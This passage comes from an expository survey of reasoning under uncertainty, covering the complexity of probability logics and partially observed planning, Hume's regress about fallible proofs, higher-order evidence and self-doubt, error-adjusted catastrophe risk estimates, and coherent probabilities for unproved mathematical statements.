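Type 2 shows why, because one of its sentences can require the domain to be finite. The sentence requires each object to have its own event, with no two of these events able to happen together and each having a probability of at least r, for some r above zero. There can then be at most 1/r objects. First-order logic alone has no sentence that is true in exactly the finite domains. A program that listed the valid sentences of type 2 could therefore be used to list the first-order sentences that are true in every finite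 domain, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can do that.

Martín Abadi and Joseph Halpern determined exactly how hard the validity problem is for first-order logics of probability. *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) restates these results and adds to them.

| Logic | Complexity of validity | What a program would need to be able to decide |
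|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | Enumerable but undecidable | Whether a proof exists |
| Types 1 and 2 | Π²₁-complete | Statements about all collections of sets of natural numbers |
| Types 1 and 2, with at most countably many objects and worlds | Π¹∞-complete | Every statement of second-order arithmetic, which quantifies over numbers and sets of numbers |
| Types 1 and 2, without "all" and "some" for real numbers | Π¹₁-complete | Statements that begin "for all sets of natural numbers" and afterwards quantify only over numbers |

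These results require very little vocabulary. Type 1 needs only one relation between two objects, such as "is heavier than", and type 2 needs only one property, such as "is fragile". Speranski and Grefenshtein show that the problems remain just as hard without addition or multiplication of probabilities. A related difficulty is that no program can compute coherent probabilities for all sentences about arithmetic.

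Abadi and Halpern showed that validity becomes decidable for both types if the number of objects has a fixed bound, and for type 1 if the language has only properties and no relations or equality.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2014), in *Monodic Fragments of Probabilistic First-order Logic*, studied a restriction of type 2 that allows domains of any size. Each statement about probabilities may mention at most one unspecified object, and the language has no variables for real numbers. Under these restrictions, a program can list the valid sentences. Validity becomes decidable if the first-order part also belongs to certain decidable fragments, such as the guarded fragment, where "all" and "some" range only over objects that stand in a stated relation. Deciding validity in the guarded fragment takes doubly exponential time with or without probabilities.

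The restriction rules out some ordinary statements. A robot can still say that every package in a room is fragile with probability above 0.9, but not that one package is more likely to be fragile than another, or that any two packages with certain features have a 0.9 probability of belonging together. Jung and colleagues also show that adding equality once again makes it impossible to list the valid sentences.

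### Planning with hidden information

The robot also has to decide what to do, including when to stop and take another reading. In a Markov decision process, the agent always sees which state it is in, and each action leads to new states with known probabilities. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that finding the best plan is P-complete if the input lists every state. The agent can find this plan by working backwards from the last decision.

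In a partially observed process, the agent receives only readings that depend on the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning is then PSPACE-complete, even if the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon (1999) showed that if the number of steps is unlimited, no program can always decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given bound.

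Much of this difficulty comes from hidden information. In the logical version of the planning problem, actions have several possible outcomes with no probabilities assigned to them, and the plan must succeed in every case.

| States listed one by one | Plan must succeed in every case | Plan must succeed with probability above a bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observed | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
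| Partially observed, limited steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Partially observed, unlimited steps | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

A game shows why partial observation is hard even without probabilities. The agent and its environment take turns setting the variables in a formula to true or false. The formula consists of several clauses joined by "and", and a hidden judge checks only one of them. The agent doesn't know which one, so it needs a strategy that makes every clause true whatever the environment does. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

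Probability itself makes planning harder when the number of steps is unlimited. With n states, a logical agent can have at most 2ⁿ − 1 sets of possible worlds (15 for the four-room flat), so a search through them must end. A probabilistic agent can give the four rooms infinitely many combinations of weights, and a plan may keep producing new ones. If the plan must succeed with probability 1, the problem is EXPTIME-complete again, because the answer depends only on which worlds have positive weight.

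Listing every state is often impractical. Jussi Rintanen (2004) studied logical planning problems that describe states by their properties, which can make the description exponentially shorter. For problems described this way, planning takes doubly exponential time in the worst case if the agent can observe only part of the state, compared with exponential time if it can observe the full state but the outcomes of its actions are uncertain.

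An agent can avoid undecidability by planning a fixed number of steps ahead. If it also discounts future rewards by a constant factor per step, it can approximate the value of the best unlimited plan as closely as it likes by planning far enough ahead. It still has to solve the PSPACE-hard problem for whatever horizon it chooses.

### Restricting the model or the reasoning

Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, describe the usual trade-off, in which a practical system can guarantee a limit on the computation needed for inference if it accepts a less expressive language, misses some valid conclusions or sometimes draws invalid ones.

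An agent can restrict its model by storing probabilities as a circuit of additions and multiplications, which Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos (2011) called a sum-product network. If the circuit meets certain conditions, the agent can compute the probability of any combination of values in time proportional to the circuit's size. But some distributions with small Bayesian networks need very large circuits, so the agent may have to approximate them.

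Domingos and William Webb (2012) applied a similar idea to statements about objects in Tractable Markov Logic. The modeller divides each object into parts, which are independent given the object's class and the relations among the parts. These restrictions let inference run in polynomial time, but they make it hard to represent relations that cut across the hierarchy of parts, such as friendships between members of different families.

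Other methods use symmetry. If every object has the same initial probabilities, a program can often reason about how many objects have a property without considering which ones. For first-order sentences with at most two variables, this takes time polynomial in the number of objects. For some sentences with three variables, the computation is hard even with this symmetry. Separate evidence about many pairs of objects breaks the symmetry.

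*A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) restricts the agent's reasoning instead, and illustrates the idea with a puzzle by Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, who is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, though most people say there isn't enough information. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her.

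To solve the puzzle, the agent must consider two cases, each of which assumes something it doesn't know. Baldi and Hosni define the depth of an inference as the number of such case splits nested inside one another, so the puzzle requires depth 1. At depth 0, the agent uses only simple rules, such as inferring A from "A and B". For any fixed depth, a program can check inferences in polynomial time, and as the depth increases, the agent's logic approaches classical logic.

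At each depth, the agent weights the cases it has considered. Its belief in a statement is the total weight of the cases from which it can derive the statement at depth 0, and the statement's plausibility is the total weight of the cases from which it cannot derive the negation. Suppose two-thirds of the balls in an urn are yellow or green and the rest are red.

| Statement about a drawn ball | Belief at depth 0 | Belief at depth 1, with an equal split |
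|---|---|---|
| Yellow or green | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 1/3 |
| Green | 0 | 1/3 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At depth 0, the agent's beliefs in yellow and in green do not add up to its belief in "yellow or green", which breaks the third probability axiom. At depth 1, the agent considers yellow and not yellow separately and can divide the weight between them. Baldi and Hosni prove that every probability assignment is the limit of a sequence of such beliefs.

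They also show that, for a fixed depth, a program can decide in polynomial time whether any suitable beliefs satisfy a set of linear constraints. The proof requires the agent to split on the same statements whatever information it starts from, and to choose them from the parts of the sentences in the problem. The proof also loosens the constraints by using belief on one side of each inequality and plausibility on the other.

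The polynomial grows quickly with depth. If the problem contains s such parts, the proof bounds the number of ways to choose the splits at depth k by s^(2ᵏ − 1). For 100 parts, this bound is 100 at depth 1, a million at depth 2 and 100 trillion at depth 3.

This agent is not logically omniscient. If it starts with no information, its belief in "A or not A" at depth 0 is 0 and its plausibility is 1. Its belief rises to 1 only after it splits on A. The same happens with harder theorems at greater depths. Until the agent reaches the depth a theorem needs, it may learn little about whether the statement is true from the gap between belief and plausibility. Logical induction gives more informative probabilities to unproved statements, but its known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

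## How should an agent allow for mistakes in its own reasoning?

An agent that stops reasoning early can still rely on the steps it has completed if they contain no mistakes. The lost robot made such a mistake when it mistook a left turn for a right. An agent that knows it sometimes makes these mistakes has reason to doubt its conclusions, even those it has proved.

### Errors in long proofs

David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that "all knowledge degenerates into probability" because people can make mistakes even when they apply the certain rules of mathematics. He concluded that anyone who remembers past mistakes should regard a new proof as only probably right. The probability depends on how often the person has been wrong and on how intricate the question is.

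Hume extended this to the simplest arithmetic. Nobody thinks a merchant is certain to add up a long column of figures correctly. But a long sum is a series of additions of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be too. Hume concluded that even a single addition falls short of certainty.

Small chances of error in each step can add up to a large chance of error in the whole proof. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, each independently right with probability 0.999. The probability that they are all right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To reach 0.99 for the whole proof, each step would have to be right with probability of about 0.99999. If the steps aren't independent, Adams's bound guarantees nothing here, because 1,000 uncertainties of 0.001 add up to 1. The theorem may be more likely to be true than the proof is to be correct, since a faulty proof can have a true conclusion.

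Rechecking helps a lot. Hume observed that a mathematician's confidence in a proof grows with each reading, and grows further when friends and then other scholars approve it. The table is based on the assumption that each check finds and corrects nine in ten of the remaining detectable errors. In the last column, one error in ten is of a kind that every checker misses, perhaps because they all learned the same false rule.

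| Number of checks | Proof is right, if checkers can find every kind of error | Proof is right, if all checkers miss one error in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

If the checks share errors, no number of them can raise the probability much above 0.90. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives real cases of errors that survived many readers. Biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years, and a standard search routine in Java had a bug that nobody noticed for nine years.

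An agent also cannot establish its reliability by consulting its own verdicts. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology*, imagines an agent that has accepted 10,000 apparent theorems and counts each as a success because it is sure the theorem is true. This is like checking a fuel gauge against its own reading. Looking the theorems up in a logic book would test the agent's reliability, because the book could show that the agent was wrong. Even proving the same theorems again would provide some evidence, since the agent might get a different result.

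### Hume's regress

Hume then applied the same argument to the agent's estimate of its own reliability. That estimate is also a judgement and may be wrong, and Hume held that a rational agent must allow for this. The new allowance is another fallible judgement, which needs its own allowance, and so on without end. Hume thought that each new doubt weakens the original belief, until none of it is left.

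Even if every doubt did reduce the agent's confidence in a belief, the agent could still keep the belief. If the first doubt removes 10% of that confidence, the second removes 1% of what remains, the third 0.1%, and so on forever, about 89% of the original confidence is left.

But a doubt need not take anything away. Suppose an agent thinks that 90% of its proofs of a certain kind are right, then realizes that it isn't sure of this figure. The true rate might be 85% or 95%, and it considers these equally likely. By the law of total probability, it should average over the two cases:

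P(the proof is right) = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.90.

The estimate has not changed. The agent may also doubt the even split between the two rates, but if it has no reason to favour one rate over the other, that doubt also averages out.

An agent that doubts its own probability estimate should not simply multiply the estimate by its confidence that the estimate is right. Suppose it is 90% sure of A, and 90% sure that this estimate is right. Multiplying gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which treats A as false whenever the estimate is wrong, although the estimate could also be wrong by being too low. If the agent then doubted its confidence in the estimate, and so on, repeated multiplication could push the probability of A towards zero. The same method would shrink the probability of "not A", but the two cannot both approach zero, because they add up to 1.

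Doubt lowers an estimate when the agent has reason to think that its errors lie mostly in one direction. Certainty is the clearest case, since a degree of belief of 1 can only be too high. Hume's first step, from knowledge to probability, is therefore sound, but the errors considered in his later steps could lie in either direction. Those steps mainly affect how the agent learns. An agent that is sure its success rate is 90% will keep that figure after finding a mistake in a proof, whereas one that considers 85% and 95% equally likely will lower its estimate for the next proof from 90% to 87.5%.

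Hume's argument has many recent defenders, who reject the objection that repeated doubt need not reduce probability. *Hume's pivotal argument, and his supposed obligation of reason* objects instead that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep doubting each doubt. Hume thought that nobody could accept the sceptical conclusion, because we can no more stop judging than stop breathing, and the later doubts are too strained to influence us. He took this as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought. But if doubts can average out, we don't need this explanation for why belief survives the regress.

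### Risk estimates that depend on a fallible argument

A probability close to 0, like one close to 1, leaves room for error mostly in one direction. Ord and colleagues apply this to calculations of the risk of a catastrophe. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The calculation gives only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. The risk that matters is

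P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

Suppose a report calculates that a catastrophe has a one in a billion (10⁻⁹) chance of happening. The report's argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

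The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. If the report had calculated a risk of 10%, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would change the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Ord and colleagues collect evidence on how often arguments are flawed:

- **Retractions.** Journals in a large medical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model put the rate at between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers never reach retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws.
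- **Simple calculations.** Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Risk analysts are probably more careful and have more time, but Ord and colleagues consider one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess for them.
- **Published statistics.** About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

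The formula uses the chance that a particular argument has a flaw serious enough to undermine its conclusion, and none of these figures measures quite that. Many rounding errors are harmless, and figures from medical papers may not apply well to physics.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating P(A) in parts instead, by asking whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory did not include radioactive heating, which physicists did not yet know about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected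 metric ones.

Their main test case is the safety of particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, physicists considered whether it could produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. One analysis used an argument of about 30 steps and put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the risk it calculated.

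The argument did have a serious flaw that experts had missed. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived, however common such disasters are. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than 10⁻¹² per year, so the experts' conclusion still held.

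This makes P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument is flawed, especially hard to estimate. Without the argument, we have to judge the risk from whatever else we know, which may be very little. The total risk depends heavily on this estimate. If we put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in the first example falls from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues therefore also work backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose we accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so the probability that the collider does this must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument has only a 10⁻⁴ chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues say that nobody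 should assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance of an error in the same safety assessment much higher, at roughly one in 10 or one in 100, and uses this as an upper bound on the risk of disaster. The bound is valid but far above any reasonable estimate, because it treats every error as if it led to disaster.

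A second argument can reduce the risk if it doesn't share the flaws of the first. Physicists studying the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would decay. They also argued that if dangerous black holes could last, cosmic rays would have produced similar ones that destroyed stars we can still see. If two such arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, independently of the other, both would be flawed only one time in a million. In the first example, this would bring the total risk back down to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. As with rechecking a proof, a mistaken assumption shared by both arguments would remove much of this benefit.

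The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that their corrected figure of one in a million is right. The average is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. Doubting their method this much makes the correction smaller but still leaves the risk about a hundred times higher than the report's figure.

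### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Besides knowing its general error rate, an agent can learn that its current condition may be impairing its reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her calculation is correct, and the readings support her conclusion to degree 0.99. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

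The altitude is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has reasoned or can reason. It isn't evidence about how much fuel Aisha has. Should it still make her less confident that she can reach Hawaii?

Christensen (2010) argues in *Higher-Order Evidence* that evidence of a possible mistake in one's reasoning should lower one's confidence in the conclusion, even if the reasoning was perfect. In one example, an experimental subject is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly infers that Ferdinand is not a bull. The subject then learns that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people very bad at such puzzles without their noticing. The subject is immune but doesn't know it. Christensen asks whether the subject could reasonably bet heavily on the answer or, if the puzzle were about a dose for a critically ill patient,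 prescribe that dose without asking someone else to check it. If not, the subject should be less confident in the answer.

The subject might argue, "My answer is right, and the drug makes people get it wrong, so I must be immune," but people affected by the drug say the same about their wrong answers, with equal conviction. Christensen concludes that the subject must to some extent "bracket" the original reasoning, that is, not rely on it when judging whether it is trustworthy.

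Aisha's altitude gives only Aisha a reason for doubt, so a colleague on the ground with the same readings can go on trusting them. New evidence that weakens old evidence usually does so for everyone. For example, if you learn that a red light is shining on a wall, the wall's red appearance becomes a poor reason for anyone to believe that the wall is red.

Philosophers disagree about how far confidence should fall. Some people told Christensen that the drugged subject should be at most 20% confident, others that the subject should stay fully confident, and others gave answers in between. One proposal is to match confidence to expected reliability, which would give Aisha 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a case where this seems unfair. Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes that a statement is true, and Ana mistakenly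 concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under this rule, each should be 60% confident in their own answer, so Anton should be no more confident than Ana, although he reasoned well. Under an amended rule, both should be 60% confident in whichever answer the evidence supports, but Ana cannot tell which one that is.

### The case for standing by a sound inference

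Suppose Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel. They still entail it after she checks her altitude, so if she ought to believe what her evidence entails, she ought to remain confident. Lowering her confidence would break a rule of rational belief that still applies to her.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2014) considers adding an exception to the rule, so that Aisha should believe what her evidence entails unless she has reason to think her reasoning is impaired. But an impaired pilot might misapply the new rule too, so it would need its own exception. This regress ends only if some rule holds whatever doubts the agent has about it, and Lasonen-Aarnio asks why that could not be the original rule.

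Those who think Aisha should keep her original confidence disagree about what else she should believe. On the "steadfast" view, she should also remain confident that her readings support her conclusion, and so dismiss the warning entirely. On the "level-splitting" view, which Lasonen-Aarnio defends, she should remain confident that she has enough fuel but doubt that her evidence supports this.

Both views have awkward consequences. On the steadfast view, Aisha could set off across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers as if she had never looked at the altimeter. Sophie Horowitz (2014) objects that the level-splitting view would let Aisha build a false record of success. After many such flights, she could count each confident conclusion as correct, relying only on the reasoning that produced it, and decide that thin air had never affected her.

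Miriam Schoenfield offers a way to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave at 10:30 but always runs late may do best by planning to leave at 10. For Aisha, the best plan to follow would be to believe whatever the readings support. But if 100 pilots at her altitude made this plan, about 50 would miscalculate and be confident of the wrong answer. They could not plan to trust only their correct calculations, because they cannot tell which ones are correct. An agent that may be impaired therefore has good reason to lower its confidence, even though a perfect reasoner would lose accuracy by doing so.

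### Why conditioning leaves no room for self-doubt

A Bayesian agent cannot lower its confidence in this way by conditioning on everything it knows. If the readings entail that there is enough fuel, then there is enough fuel in every possible world that contains those readings, whatever the altitude, so the probability stays at 1. If the readings support the conclusion only to degree 0.99, the probability stays at 0.99, because the altitude gives no further evidence about the fuel.

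Suppose an air traffic controller hears Aisha's conclusion and her altitude but cannot see her readings. If the controller started with no view about the fuel, a degree of belief of 0.5 in her conclusion would be right. To bracket her reasoning, Aisha has to put herself in the controller's position, treating her conclusion as the output of an unreliable instrument and leaving out the readings that produced it. But conditionalization requires her to use all her evidence, including the readings.

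The same problem arises for a theorem T that an agent has proved. Let M be the statement that the agent believes T by mistake and T is false. A coherent agent gives T probability 1, so it must give M probability 0. Learning that its coffee was drugged would not change this, because a theorem has probability 1 conditional on any evidence. Ord and colleagues' formula has the same limitation. Whether a calculation is correct is a matter of logic, so a logically omniscient agent would never give a calculation a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

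Christensen argues that nothing could justify even an ideal agent's certainty that it makes no mistakes. A perfect record so far does not rule out a mistake in the next proof, and even a perfect reasoner could receive strong but misleading evidence that someone had drugged it.

Christensen concludes that three ideals of rationality conflict. An agent should obey the probability axioms, proportion its beliefs about its own reliability to the evidence, and let those beliefs affect its confidence in its conclusions. An agent that has proved a theorem but has reason to doubt its reasoning cannot do all three. Christensen still counts obeying the axioms as an ideal, but thinks an agent with limited evidence may be more rational if it violates them.

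An agent that doubts a theorem can also get inconsistent probabilities for ordinary claims. Suppose it gives "theorem T is false" a probability of 0.01 and "it will rain" a probability of 0.30. Because T cannot be false, "T is false or it will rain" is logically equivalent to "it will rain", so it should have probability 0.30. But T also cannot be false while it rains, so the third probability axiom requires the agent to add the two probabilities, which gives 0.31.

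Self-doubt about ordinary statements is easier to model. In Roush's (2009) approach, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent estimates how often statements are true when it believes them to a given degree. If it learns that only 80% of the statements it believes to degree 0.99 are true, it can lower its confidence in such a statement to 0.80, but this method does not help with theorems.

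Daniel Garber (1983) suggested letting the agent be uncertain about some logical facts by treating them as ordinary statements. The agent could then ask how probable it is that the sentence "T" is true, given that the agent seems to have proved it and may have been drugged. Christensen objects that Garber's agent must still be certain of every truth of propositional logic, although a drug could affect its reasoning about those too. Christensen also objects that the agent's proof would count only as something that looks like a proof, so a careful reasoner would be no more rational than a careless one who had equally good reason to trust their own reasoning.

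## Can an agent hold coherent probabilities about statements it has not proved?

An agent can be uncertain about mathematics without doubting its own reasoning, because it has not done the calculation. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard example in 1967: a person has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory of personal probability, the person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Hacking replied in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that the problem affects every logical consequence of what a person knows.

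### Savage's digit

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Peano arithmetic can reproduce the calculation of this digit as a proof, so "the digit is a 7" is a theorem, and a coherent agent must give it probability 1 before computing anything. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* how strong this demand is. "If 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7" is also a theorem, so the agent must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

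Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1. These probabilities add up to 1 and break only the rule that every theorem has probability 1. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the agent only by first calculating the digit, and the agent would have to do the same calculation to notice anything wrong with its prices.

The agent also needs the probability of 0.1 to decide whether the calculation is worth doing. Suppose a correct answer wins $1. A blind guess is worth 10 cents on average and a computed answer is worth $1, so the agent should compute the digit if doing so costs less than 90 cents. A coherent agent cannot make this comparison, because it is already certain of the digit.

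Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, ask how likely it is that a certain number begins with a 1, when the calculation is too long for anyone to finish. The number is a tower of powers, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. About 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1, so 0.301 seems the only reasonable answer. But Peano arithmetic (PA) settles the question in principle, so a coherent agent has to answer 0 or 1.

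### Probabilities that change with thought

The British statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for agents with limited time. Good held that thinking alone can change a probability. For example, a chess player who analyses a position may change their mind about who is winning, although the pieces have not moved.

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* examines a version of this idea called "evolving probability". When the agent learns that a hypothesis h implies a piece of evidence e, it sets P(e | h) to 1 and then makes its other degrees of belief as coherent as it can. Coherence is only a goal, so the probability axioms do little to constrain what the agent should believe at any given time.

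The rule also does not determine the new probabilities. Suppose P(h) = 0.4 and P(h ∧ e) = 0.3 when the agent proves that h implies e. The two numbers must now be equal, but the agent could lower P(h) to 0.3, raise P(h ∧ e) to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. The proof could therefore count against h, make no difference to it, or support it.

Garber's most serious objection comes from the history of science. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. This gave Einstein more confidence in the theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule cannot explain why. The drift was already certain, so P(e) was 1, which makes P(h | e) equal to P(h). Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

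Garber argues that Einstein learned that the theory implied the drift. A logically omniscient agent would have known this as soon as it considered the theory. Evolving probability does not help, because it sets P(e | h) to 1, which is already its value when e is certain. So an agent that cannot learn logical facts also has trouble learning from ordinary evidence.

### Coherence relative to what the agent has worked out

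Hacking proposed applying the rules of coherence only to logical relations the agent knows about. If A implies B but the agent does not know this, it may be more confident of A than of B. Once it has proved the implication, P(B) must be at least as large as P(A). Hacking also allowed that a person can know A and know "if A then B" without knowing B, because they have never combined the two. Allowing this means giving up the distribution axiom.

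Under this rule, an agent that has not computed the digit of π may give each possibility a probability of 0.1. But it may also give 7 a probability of 0.99 for no reason, as long as the other nine probabilities add up to 0.01. Garrabrant and colleagues object more generally that relaxing a constraint until the agent finds a proof does not determine what the agent should believe before then. Garber objects that the rule preserves little of the mathematics of probability and makes the theory depend on the notion of knowledge, which has its own philosophical problems.

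### "A implies B" as an atomic sentence

Garber wanted agents to learn logical facts by conditionalization, just as they learn from observations. To do this, an agent must first give "h implies e" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which coherence seems to forbid.

Garber's solution was to give the agent a small language for the problem at hand, which he compares to building a hand-held calculator instead of a scientific robot that can express everything. The language treats h, e and "h implies e" as three atomic sentences, which have no internal structure. Any combination of true and false for the three is a possible world. Some of these worlds make "h implies e" false even if h does imply e, so the agent can be uncertain about whether h implies e without violating the probability axioms.

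One more condition connects the third sentence to its intended meaning:

P(h ∧ e ∧ "h implies e") = P(h ∧ "h implies e").

The agent therefore assigns probability 0 to worlds where h is true and h implies e, but e is false. Garber proved that an agent can meet this condition and still be uncertain about every implication in the language, except those from a tautology to a contradiction, which must have probability 0.

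The table gives Garber's numerical example, in which the agent is already certain of e.

| | h implies e | h does not imply e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the agent learns that h implies e, its degree of belief in h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Discovering this logical connection allows the old evidence e to support the new theory h.

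The example shows that such a rise is possible, but Garber's conditions do not require it. If the first column were 0.1 and 0.3 and the second were 0.3 and 0.3, the probability of h would still start at 0.4, but the same discovery would lower it to 0.25. Garber accepts that someone would have to check whether Einstein's degrees of belief, and those of other scientists in similar cases, were of the right kind.

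In *Putting on the Garber style?*, Howson (2017) argues that Garber's approach and its successors have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the problem of old evidence. Howson thinks ordinary Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution.

Garber's method also stops working if the language contains arithmetic. If h and e belong to a formal language, "h implies e" means that there is a proof of e from h, which PA can express as a statement about numbers. Whenever such a statement is true, PA can prove it by checking the proof, so a coherent agent must be certain of it. Garber's agent can be uncertain only because its language treats "h implies e" as an atomic sentence, without the arithmetic that defines it.

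### Limited resources

In 2004, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that an agent assign probabilities only to a limited collection of sentences it is considering. These probabilities need to respect only the logical relations that the agent can prove with its available resources.

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a number near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so it might start with a probability of 1/230. If it finds that the number is odd, the probability doubles to 1/115. If it then finds that the number is not a multiple of 3, the probability rises to 1/77, and if it also rules out multiples of 5, to 1/61. Each probability is reasonable for an agent that has done only that much work, even though the number was either prime or not from the start.

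The probability an agent assigns to a statement about a number depends on which other numbers it compares that number with, and the agent may have to revise its probabilities when it considers more sentences. Gaifman accepts this dependence on context. The agent then has many assignments, each covering a limited set of sentences, instead of one for all of arithmetic, and these assignments may be inconsistent with one another.

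### A single assignment for all of arithmetic

In the 1950s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam began to argue that a theory of learning from evidence needs a language rich enough for all of empirical science. He also compared such a theory to the design of a learning machine, which suggests that the probabilities should be computable. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that these two aims conflict once the language contains arithmetic. How badly they conflict depends on what other conditions the probabilities must satisfy.

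| Conditions, in addition to the probability axioms | How accessible the probabilities can be |
|---|---|
| Certainty of PA's theorems, and Gaifman's condition | No formula of arithmetic defines them |
| Certainty of PA's theorems | Computable in the limit, but not computable |
| Certainty of the truths of propositional logic only | Computable |

Gaifman's condition, which Gaifman introduced in 1964, concerns statements about all numbers or all objects in an endless list. It requires the probability of a universal statement to be the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts:

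P(for every x, A(x)) = the limit of P(A(0) ∧ A(1) ∧ … ∧ A(n)) as n grows.

Gaifman's condition is natural if "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. It also lets an agent learn general statements from examples. Suppose an agent initially gives probability 0.2 to "all swans are white" and 0.25 to "the first 100 swans are white". After seeing 100 white swans, it gives "all swans are white" probability 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. Under Gaifman's condition, the initial probability that the first n swans are white falls towards 0.2 as n grows, so the agent's updated probability approaches 1 as it sees more white swans. Without the condition, the initial probability might never fall below 0.25, and the agent would then stay at 0.8 however many more white swans it saw.

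In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues prove that there are probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition and several other requirements. But an existence proof need not provide a way to find them.

### How Gaifman's condition turns probability into truth

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A finite calculation can prove or disprove this for any particular even number, so a coherent agent gives every true instance probability 1 and every false instance probability 0. If all the instances are true, every finite conjunction of them has probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the conjecture. If any instance is false, the conjecture has probability 0. The agent's probability therefore matches the truth even if nobody has found a proof or a counterexample.

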